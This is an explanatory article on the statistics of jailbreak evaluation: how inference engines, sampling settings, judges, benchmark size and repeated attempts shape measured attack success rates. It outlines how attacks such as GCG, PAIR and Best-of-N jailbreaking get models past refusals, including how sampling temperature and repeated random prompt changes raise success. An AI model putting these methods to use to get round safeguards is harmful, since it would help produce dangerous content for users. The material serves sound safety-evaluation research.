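# How inference software, sampling settings and sample size affect measured jailbreak success rates

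## What an attack success rate measures

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of running a language model, that gets the model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers usually summarize a jailbreak's strength as one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the fraction of tested harmful requests for which a human or automatic judge decides that the attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people use these percentages to argue that one model is safer than another, that a safeguard helped, or that a new attack beats an old one. Each of these arguments relies on a difference between two rates, and a rate depends on many things besides the attack and the model.

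### From request to verdict

An evaluator might start with a request for a phishing email and apply an attack to it. Most attacks rewrite the request or surround it with other text, but some leave the wording alone and change how the model runs. Software then wraps the result in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from the user's turn and mark where the answer should start. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

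The target model, whose safeguards the evaluator is testing, takes in the tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a length limit. An attempt is one response to one request. A judge then labels the response a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model with written instructions. The ASR is the average of these verdicts over all the requests.

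An inference engine is the program that loads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and generates the text. Common engines include vLLM, llama.cpp, Ollama and Transformers. Engines often use batching, processing several requests together on the same hardware to save time. Many also support quantization, which uses fewer bits to store or compute with the weights so that the model needs less memory. Both can alter the arithmetic slightly, and a small change in the token scores sometimes changes which token is generated.

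The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that outputs vary even when an evaluator has turned off random sampling, for instance because the provider batches requests. Quantization, engine bugs and a misconfigured chat template can also degrade a model in ways that do not show up in aggregate results. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes attacks on safeguards, but both use the same inference software to generate text.

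### Choosing the next token

The model's scores do not settle which token comes next. The engine first turns them into probabilities, using a number called the temperature, T. In the standard form, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out, the probability of a token is proportional to exp(score/T):

probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) ÷ sum of exp(score of j / T) over all tokens j

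A low temperature (T) concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that only two tokens can open the answer, one that begins a refusal and has a score of 4, and one that begins to comply and has a score of 1. The compliant opening then has a probability of 4.7% at T = 1, 18% at T = 2 and about 0.2% at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always takes the highest-scoring token, so here the model would refuse every time.

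Engines commonly drop unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either way the engine rescales the surviving probabilities so that they sum to one. In the example at T = 1, the refusing token alone holds more than 95% of the probability. A top-p of 0.9 therefore removes the compliant opening altogether, and its chance falls from 4.7% to zero. Holtzman and colleagues wanted better prose: sampling from the long tail of improbable tokens made text incoherent. Safety did not come into it, yet the same setting can decide whether a rare compliant answer ever appears. (Real answers do not hang on one token, of course. A model can open with a refusal and then comply anyway.)

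Sampling uses random numbers, and a random seed is the number that starts the generator that produces them. Repeating a run with the same seed, software and hardware should in principle give the same result. That result is one of many that the same settings could produce with different seeds, so it may not be typical.

These settings vary even within one study. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran two older models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, in Ollama at temperature 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.9 and seed 0. For a third model, Qwen3, they used temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. A temperature of 0.8 is Ollama's documented default, so anyone who installs the program and changes nothing is sampling at random.

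### The rate as an estimate

Once sampling is random, an evaluator has to decide how many attempts each request gets. Nguyen and colleagues write out the usual calculation. With n requests and up to N attempts at each,

ASR@N = (number of requests with at least one successful attempt among N) ÷ n

ASR@N is the fraction of requests for which the model complies in at least one of N responses. If a model refuses a request 99 times and complies once, ASR@100 counts that request as a full success. With N = 1, ASR@N is the one-shot ASR.

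The per-request success probability is the chance that one attempt at a request succeeds under fixed settings. Under greedy decoding it is 0 or 1, apart from the effects of small disturbances such as those from batching. Under random sampling it can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The one-shot ASR estimates the average of these probabilities over the requests. ASR@N estimates the average chance of at least one success in N attempts, which is never lower than the one-shot average and can be far higher.

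So a reported ASR is an estimate of an unknown quantity, and it makes sense to write down what that quantity depends on:

true rate = f(target model, configuration, requests, number of attempts, judge)

Here the target model is the model being attacked, and the configuration covers the system prompt, the chat template, the sampling settings, the length limit, and the engine with its numerical precision. The judge fits a little awkwardly in the list because it only stands in for a definition of harmful help, and people want to know whether a response meets that definition. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore keep the judge and the definition separate. Many papers never state a definition, so they count a response as a success whenever the judge passes it.

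An attack success rate can also describe either these 100 requests or all requests of this kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency, makes this distinction between performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and performance on the wider population of similar questions. The success rate on the wider population is harder to estimate, because the choice of the 100 requests adds uncertainty. Claims that a model is safe, or that an attack is strong, are nearly always about the wider population.

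### The three common sets of requests

Much of the published work draws its requests from one of three public benchmarks. The oldest is AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues built for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It contains 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings that an attack should make the model reproduce word for word. Later studies mostly use the instructions, and often only some of them. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, test 50 that earlier researchers had chosen to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates.

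*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviors; 400 are text and 110 come with an image. It reserves 100 for development and 410 for testing, and standardizes the evaluation in three steps: generating the attack inputs, generating the responses, and classifying them. A response counts as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if it did it badly, so that a weak model isn't rated safe because it is incompetent.

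*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has the smallest set, with 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories. Of these, 55 are new and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. It also includes 100 harmless requests on matching topics to catch models that refuse too much. Chao and colleagues fix the system prompts, chat templates, sampling, response length and judge because they say changes in tokenization, sampling or system prompt can make results highly variable.

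All three groups tested the same automated attack, GCG, on the same model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Each group ran it on one request at a time.

| | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 instructions, 500 strings | 510 | 100 |
| Sampling | varied by model | greedy | greedy |
| Response length | not standardized | 512 tokens | 150 tokens |
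| Automatic judge | search for refusal phrases | fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 70B with written instructions |
| ASR of GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat | 56% | 31.8% | 3% |

Based on the table, it is possible that none of the three groups made a mistake, though someone who knew only the last row might conclude that two of them had.

### Why two rates differ

Two measured rates can differ because they estimate different quantities, because at least one of them is biased, or because of chance.

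The easiest cause of differing results to overlook is that papers use the name ASR for different quantities. In the AdvBench paper's table of results on commercial models, one version of the attack scores 34.3% on GPT-3.5 and 31.7% on PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues generated one answer per request at temperature 0 for GPT-3.5, but for PaLM-2 they sampled eight answers at temperature 0.9 and counted a success if any of the eight complied. The paper's text describes both procedures, but the table puts a one-shot ASR next to an ASR@8, and PaLM-2's one-shot rate may well have been much lower.

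The choice of attack settings can also change the measured success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps revising the request, against Mistral-7B on 100 HarmBench requests. It used nine configurations, varying the second model's instructions and the number of rounds. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average over all nine was 39.7%. With the number of rounds at its maximum, the attack succeeded on 88% of requests using at least one of the three sets of instructions. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. An attack developer will tend to quote the 69%, while the 88% should matter more to a defender facing someone who tries every option.

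Bias is a consistent error in one direction relative to what the procedure is meant to measure, and testing more requests doesn't remove it. Judges are an obvious source. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of unsuccessful responses, a model that never complies will show a one-shot ASR of about 10%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 AdvBench requests without any attack, 100 times each. The ASR was 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases and 50% when a language model applied stricter criteria. Some of the answers that contained no refusal were incoherent. An informal manual reading gave roughly 42%, so the phrase search looks badly biased as a measure of harmful help, though it may be fine as a measure of whether the model ever fails to refuse.

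Whether a gap is bias or a difference in the quantity measured depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. Response length is a disputed example. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of generated tokens alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge searched for fixed phrases, and they treated length as a setting that everyone should hold constant. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect the judge, because the measured rates fell as responses grew longer and extra words at the end are unlikely to make a harmful answer harmless. Their reading seems better, at least for answers that were already harmful when the shorter limit cut them off. For those answers, holding the length constant makes two studies comparable, but both can still be wrong.

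A measured ASR depends partly on chance, through both the choice of requests and the sampling of responses. Another 50 requests of the same kind might be easier or harder, and the same request can fail on one run and succeed on the next with nothing changed. With 50 requests, one changed verdict moves the ASR by two percentage points, and a confidence interval shows how far chance could plausibly move it. When a replication reuses the original requests under random sampling, only the sampling of responses can still change the ASR by chance.

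Chance can be ruled out as the main cause of the gap between the 56% and 3% success rates for GCG on Llama 2, because each rate comes from 100 requests and a 53-point gap is too large to be luck at that sample size. Chao and colleagues believe their lower rates for GCG are mainly due to harder requests and a more conservative judge, but they give no measured breakdown. Harder requests would change the quantity being measured, while a more conservative judge would change the bias of the measurement.

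The three causes also need different remedies. Sending more requests reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct bias or differences in what was measured. A better judge can rescore saved responses and remove some of the bias. If two studies measured different quantities, the only remedy is to recompute one study's rate to match what the other measured, which requires a record of every attempt and its settings. The evidence on sampling, engines, hardware and judges can be grouped by the same three causes. For example, raising the temperature changes the quantity being measured, a faulty chat template biases the result, and changing the seed adds only random variation.

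## What a small sample of requests can show

The binomial model is the usual way to calculate how far chance alone can move a measured ASR. It treats every request as an independent trial with the same probability of success, p, which here is the true one-shot ASR. With n requests, the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k requests out of n. Real requests differ in difficulty, but this does no harm as long as the evaluator draws them at random from a large population and makes one attempt at each, because every draw then succeeds with the average probability p.

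### Intervals for one rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured rate, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true rate in 95% of experiments. The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is calculated from the binomial model. Its lower end is the value of p at which the probability of k or more successes is 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which the probability of k or fewer successes is 2.5%.

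Five successes in 10 requests give a measured rate of 50% with an interval from 19% to 81%, so the model could usually refuse or usually comply. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests, also a 50% rate, give an interval from 42% to 58%. The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so halving its width takes about four times as many.

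If no request succeeds, the true rate p can still be well above zero. The chance of no successes in n requests is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So an evaluator who sees no successes in 100 requests can rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the upper limit to 3.6% for 100 requests. With 10 requests, the one-sided and two-sided limits are 26% and 31%. Someone who tries a published attack on five requests and gets five refusals has learned very little, because an attack with a true ASR of 30% fails five times in a row 17% of the time.

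### Where the usual error bar fails

Papers that report uncertainty mostly use a simpler formula:

measured ASR ± 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the formula for language model evaluations in general, and assumes many questions.

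In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many evaluations are too small for confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). They simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and on smaller sets it did so less often.

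The shortfall averages 2.5 points, but the formula fails worst near 0% and 100%, where attack success rates often lie. When no request succeeds, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. If the true rate is 2% and the evaluator tests 50 requests, this happens in 36% of experiments. With one success in 10, the formula gives an interval from −9% to 29%, while the exact interval runs from 0.3% to 45%.

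Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which corrects the simple formula and works well for rates near 0% or 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all rates are equally likely. They find the exact interval safe but wider than necessary. For 5 successes in 10, the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared more methods on samples under 100 and also chose the Wilson interval for a single success rate. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed results, because they were almost always too narrow. Jailbreak research has this problem too. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a bootstrap interval of 0% to 0% for attacks with no successes on 100 requests, alongside the exact upper limit of 3.6%.

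### Telling two rates apart

Most claims about jailbreaks compare two rates, and a comparison needs more data than a single estimate. Suppose one attack has a true ASR of 30% and another 20%, and the evaluator tests each on its own random set of requests. The usual design goals are a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The number of requests per attack is then

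n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the two goals. Miller's sample-size formula reduces to this one when the two sets of requests are independent and each request gets one attempt. With 100 requests per attack the power is about 38%, and with 50 it is about 21%. An evaluator with 50 requests per attack would therefore miss this difference about four times in five.

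Published studies often test only a small sample of requests. Beyer and colleagues list papers that tested 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, usually a subset of a larger benchmark. The table gives exact intervals for these counts and for 500, the size of the AdvBench instruction set. Its last column uses the sample-size formula.

| Requests | 95% interval if half succeed | Upper limit if none succeed | Lowest rate distinguishable from 20% with 80% power |
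|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34% to 66% | 8.8% | 48% |
| 50 | 36% to 64% | 7.1% | 45% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 3.6% | 38% |
| 159 | 42% to 58% | 2.3% | 34% |
| 500 | 46% to 54% | 0.7% | 28% |

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on 50 requests and say they do not claim statistical significance for the differences they found. With a language model as judge, GCG succeeded on 14 of the 50 requests against Qwen3 and PAIR succeeded on 10, a gap of 8 percentage points. If the two results were independent, a rough 95% interval for that gap would run from about −9 to 25 points, so the data don't show which attack works better. Against Vicuna, an attack that rewords the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 points. The interval for that gap is about 13 to 51 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

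### More requests or more attempts

An evaluator with only 100 requests can send each one many times to try to make up for the small sample. How much this helps depends on how much the requests differ from one another.

Write pᵢ for the success probability of request i. If the evaluator makes m independent attempts at it, the fraction that succeed varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m (variance is the square of the standard error). The pᵢ themselves also vary from request to request. The two sources of variation add up, and averaging over n requests divides both by n:

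variance of the measured ASR = between-request variance / n + mean of p(1 − p) / (n × m)

Only the second term contains m. More attempts can shrink that term to nothing, but they leave the first one untouched.

If the success probability p has a mean of 0.2 and a between-request variance of 0.08, the mean of p(1 − p) is mean × (1 − mean) − between-request variance = 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. With 100 requests and one attempt at each, the variance of the measured success rate is 0.0008 + 0.0008 = 0.0016, so the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. Ten attempts at each request reduce the standard error to 3.0 points and a hundred attempts reduce it to 2.8, after which more attempts at the same requests would barely reduce it. Testing 198 requests once each would give the same precision as testing 100 requests 100 times each, with 198 responses instead of 10,000.

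The numbers in this example are not extreme. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models per-request success probabilities with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The Beta distribution with this example's mean and variance puts 37% of requests below a success probability of 1% and about 17% above 50%. When many requests almost never succeed and some usually do, an evaluator learns little from repeating the same requests.

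Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms on a different task. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. About 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, compared with a limit of 29% in the worked case above. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and they warn that the result may not hold at higher temperatures, where single attempts vary more.

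Repetition makes more sense when each new request is expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of attempts:

best m = √[(mean of p(1 − p) / between-request variance) × (cost of a new request / cost of one response)]

Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG, which searches for a separate attack text for each request, uses 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model over its input) per request with default settings. Generating a 500-token response takes about 500. By this rough count, a new request takes roughly 500 times as much computation as a response, and with the variances of the worked case the best m is about 23. For an attack that reuses one fixed template, adding a request from an existing benchmark takes almost no extra work, so it is better to make one attempt at each of as many requests as possible.

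Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. Greedy decoding removes the second term, the variance within requests, because every p becomes 0 or 1, but it makes the success probabilities differ more between requests. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single attempt stays at 1/4, but repeated attempts can no longer reduce it.

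With one attempt at each of n randomly drawn requests, the two terms of the decomposition add up to exactly p(1 − p)/n, where p is the mean success probability. The binomial interval therefore already covers the randomness from both drawing requests and sampling responses, contrary to the remark by Beyer and colleagues that random sampling of responses adds to the binomial uncertainty.

#### The same requests or new ones

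If the evaluator cares only about these 100 requests, the between-request term drops out. In the worked case, 100 attempts per request then give a standard error of 0.28 points instead of 2.8. The smaller figure does not apply to claims about the wider population, which most evaluations are meant to support, as Wang (2025) also argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. It is suitable for a replication that reuses the original requests, where repeated attempts are very effective for detecting changes that are not due to chance.

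A common mistake is to pool all attempts as if they were independent trials. For 100 requests with 100 attempts each, entering 10,000 trials into the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points, which is seven times too small for new requests and somewhat too large for the fixed set. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, with five runs per problem, the pooled interval was about two times too narrow for new problems and about two times too wide for the fixed ones.

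*The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, uses pooled intervals of this kind, counting 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each as 5,000 trials. If the five runs of a prompt always agreed, an interval for new prompts would have to be 2.2 times as wide. With 1,000 prompts, even the wider interval would be only about 6 points across, so the mistake matters little, but it would matter a great deal with 50 prompts.

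### Comparing on the same requests

The calculation that gave 290 requests assumed that each attack is tested on a separate set. Evaluators usually run both attacks, or both settings, on the same requests, which helps if they compare the results request by request. A request that is hard for one attack is often hard for the other, and this comparison cancels out the shared difficulty.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the information lies in the requests where the two attacks disagree. Suppose attack A succeeds on 30 of 100 requests and attack B on 20. Those totals can come about in very different ways:

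| | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | 95% interval for A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same requests | 18 | 12 | 2 | 68 | 2.4 to 17.3 |
| Mostly different requests | 5 | 25 | 15 | 55 | −2.5 to 22.1 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 if each disagreement were a coin toss. That probability is 1.3%, so A is very probably stronger. For a 25 to 15 split it is 15%, which is too high to conclude that either is stronger. The intervals in the table use the Bonett-Price method, which adds one to each of the two disagreement counts before applying a bell-curve formula. Arawjo found it the most dependable method for small paired samples, ahead of a Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues had proposed.

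Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired formula. For attacks with success rates of 30% and 20% and a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, pairing reduces the requirement from 290 requests for each attack to about 147 that both share. Kotawala also warns that some common sample-size calculators return a figure for one group, so a user who then applies the textbook discount for pairing ends up with half the number needed (515 instead of 1,028 in Kotawala's example).

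Pairing also makes repeated attempts more useful. Suppose two settings each have the variances of the worked case, and the success probabilities of the 100 requests have a correlation of 0.9 between the settings. With separate sets of requests and one attempt each, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points. Pairing alone reduces it to 4.2, a hundred attempts per request alone reduce it to 4.0, and both together reduce it to 1.3. Pairing removes most of the variation between requests, so the remaining error comes mainly from the randomness of single responses, which repetition can average out. Wang reports the same pattern in a very large set of model comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between typical models fell from 11 points to between 2 and 4 when Wang combined pairing with averaging.

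So repeating each request makes the measured ASR of one attack on one model only slightly more precise, but it can make a comparison between two temperatures or two inference engines much more precise, because the requests stay the same and most of them keep roughly the same difficulty.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used paired tests to compare Qwen3's responses to harmful requests with its reasoning mode off and on. It tested four model sizes, with one response per request in each mode. On requests where both modes produced an answer, reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers by 6.2, 9.2, 3.2 and 1.7 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. The difference was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes.

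A paired test requires the verdict on each request from both runs. Someone who repeats an experiment but has only the original paper's percentage must use the unpaired calculation, even if the requests are identical.

### Near-duplicate requests

The formulas so far assume that requests are independent, but AdvBench contains many near-duplicates. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse another, so the second refusal adds little information.

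Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (g − 1) × ρ

Here g is the number of requests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ρ = 0 the grouping is harmless, and with ρ = 1 each group counts as a single request. (Pooling repeated attempts is the same mistake, with each request as a group of its own attempts.)

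Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how large the effect can be, using school mathematics problems made from templates by changing the names and numbers. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. With 10 templates and 10 versions of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, but in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

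The correlation within a template was about 0.74. With the same correlation, a set of 500 harmful requests made up of 50 themes with 10 wordings each would give about as much information as 65 independent requests. This is not evidence that AdvBench requests are correlated that strongly. When Qiu grouped programming tasks by the software project they came from, the correlation was only about 0.04. In three language benchmarks that Miller checked, allowing for groups multiplied the standard error by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.

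Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within groups to the usual formula. But it needs a fair number of groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives intervals that are too narrow on small test sets. Ten themes are too few to estimate how much themes differ. Removing near-duplicates before the test is simpler and leaves fewer requests to run.

When a benchmark uses a fixed list of topic categories instead of drawing them at random, differences between categories need not widen the interval. Qiu demonstrates this with a set of 500 mathematics problems. The ordinary interval contained the true score 99% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels stayed fixed, and 58% of the time when the mix changed from draw to draw.

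### Why large results tend to shrink

Two runs of the same experiment will usually differ by chance. If the true ASR is 50% and each run uses a fresh set of 50 requests, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of 10 points, so gaps of up to 20 points are unremarkable. If neither run was picked for its result, the second rate is as likely to be higher as lower.

When a team publishes only the best of several results, a repeat is more likely to give a lower ASR than a higher one. Suppose a team tries ten versions of an attack, all with a true ASR of 30%, each on a separate set of 50 requests. The standard error is 6.5 points, and the highest of the ten measured ASRs will average about 40%. If the team publishes that version, an exact repeat will give 30% on average. With 500 requests per version, the highest measured ASR would average only about 33%.

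Beyer and colleagues observe that most papers report an attack at one operating point, typically the one with the highest ASR that the available resources allow. Luck does not explain all of the advantage this selection gives. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested nine configurations of PAIR on 100 requests. The best beat the average by 29 points, and chance could account for about 7 of those at most. A repeat of that configuration should therefore still give a high rate, though probably a somewhat lower one.

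A preference for statistically significant results has a similar effect. If the two attacks with true rates of 30% and 20% are tested on 50 requests each, the measured gap has to be at least about 17 points to reach significance, so a study this small will often miss the real 10-point difference. The experiments that do reach significance exaggerate it, with an average gap of about 22 points. With 290 requests per attack, that average is about 11 points.

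Comparing more attacks requires more requests per attack. Eight attacks make 28 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.4 false differences even if all eight were equally strong. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 28. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 20% one then takes about 580 requests per attack instead of 290.

A replicator can allow for selection by planning for a smaller effect than the published one. A sample just large enough to detect an effect of the published size will often be too small to detect the real effect.

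### The case for small sets

Beyer and colleagues want larger benchmarks, but they also give reasons to use small ones. They estimate that attacking one request takes 256,000 forward passes with GCG and about 60,000 with PAIR, so larger test sets would shut out academic groups with little computing power. Small sets also let researchers test ideas faster, and they are good enough when the effect is large. Their example is work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who showed with 50 requests that attacks adapted to each model can reach very high success rates.

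A small sample can be enough to show that an attack is strong. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 93% to 100%, and a weak attack would be very unlikely to produce that result. Testing whether the success rate exceeds a fixed threshold can also take few requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes such a test, and sets the sample size from the acceptable rate of false passes and the desired power. For a threshold of 50%, a true rate of 70%, 5% false passes and 80% power, this kind of calculation gives about 37 requests.

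Their other argument is weaker. They cite evidence that 100 carefully selected questions can stand in for the more than 15,000 in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But MMLU measures capability, and a new attack may succeed on quite different requests from older ones, so a subset that represented the full set well for past attacks may not do so for the next one.

Many papers use small sets of requests to rank attacks or defenses of similar strength, but small sets do this badly. Beyer and colleagues report that key results of a 2024 study by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive on the public datasets alone. They also point out that using a small set saves less work than it seems to, because when every paper picks its own 50 requests, the next group has to rerun all the earlier attacks on its own selection to compare results. They propose that each new benchmark include a small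 fixed subset for development, and that authors run the full set for their main claims.

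## How success rises with the number of attempts

An attempt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If N attempts at the same request are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99.9% after 1,000. For small p, the chance passes 50% after about 0.7/p attempts.

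The formula holds only if p stays the same and earlier results do not influence later attempts. It fits an attacker who repeatedly sends the same request or makes a new random change to it each time, but not attacks like PAIR, which revise the prompt after each refusal.

### Why the average is not enough

ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all the requests in a benchmark, where p is the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds. Putting the average p into the formula instead often gives a far higher number. For example, a benchmark with a one-shot ASR of 1% has an ASR@100 of 63% if every request has p = 1%. If 1% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, ASR@N stays at 1% for any number of attempts.

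| Requests with an average p of 1% | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 1% | 1% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| 1% always succeed, 99% never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given one-shot ASR, ASR@N is highest when all requests are equally hard, so using the average p in the formula gives an upper limit on ASR@N. The one-shot ASR alone is not enough to calculate ASR@100.

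The average p gives the right answer when each attempt uses a new request drawn at random, as in the binomial model. It gives the wrong answer when the same requests are retried, because the easy ones succeed early and later attempts only matter for the hard ones.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known measurements at large N come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The attack makes small random changes to how a request is written, displayed or spoken, and tries again until the judge flags a response as harmful or the attempts run out. For text, they used 159 HarmBench requests, temperature 1 and up to 10,000 attempts per request. They also checked every flagged response by hand, since a judge's errors accumulate over attempts.

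Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. With the attack, its ASR was 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000. GPT-4o's ASR rose from 50% to 89% over the same range. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none of the plain requests but reached 50% at N = 10,000. These models are long out of date, but the way their rates grow still matters when comparing results from different numbers of attempts.

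A replication with a hundredth of the attempts (N = 100) should produce an ASR of about 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone who compared that with the published 78% might conclude that the attack had failed to replicate, even though it had replicated exactly. With only 50 requests, chance would spread the result over roughly 27% to 55%. The shortfall also depends on the model. The first 100 attempts produced 53% to 71% of the eventual successes on the Claude and GPT models, but only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models, so Gemini 1.5 Pro should show an ASR of about 11% to 15% at N = 100.

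Prompts that worked once often fail when a replicator reuses them to save effort. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text prompt another 100 times at temperature 1, and the prompts produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time on average, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt had been selected because one response happened to succeed, so this drop is another case of a selected result shrinking when repeated.

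Sending the same request many times is a weaker attack than randomly changing it for each attempt. After 500 attempts, the ASR on three text models was 3.5 to 22 times as high with the random changes as without them.

The measured rates followed a simple curve over several orders of magnitude:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

This is a power law, so it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) nearly equals the failure rate, 1 − ASR. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two published rates imply an exponent b of about 0.28 and an ASR of very roughly 18% at N = 10.

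### Where the power law comes from

The power law is puzzling because (1 − p)^N falls exponentially, much faster than any power of N. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues checked the 159 requests one by one and found that each follows the exponential. The power law appears only in the average and comes from the hardest requests.

The Beta distribution shows how this works. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), where a small α puts many requests close to zero. To find the average failure rate after N attempts, multiply the density by (1 − p)^N and integrate. The multiplication only changes β to β + N, so the result is a ratio of two normalizing constants:

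average of (1 − p)^N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which gives the law that *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Requests for which all N attempts fail mostly have a per-attempt success probability p below about 1/N. If p follows a Beta distribution across requests, the share of requests in that range is proportional to (1/N)^α.

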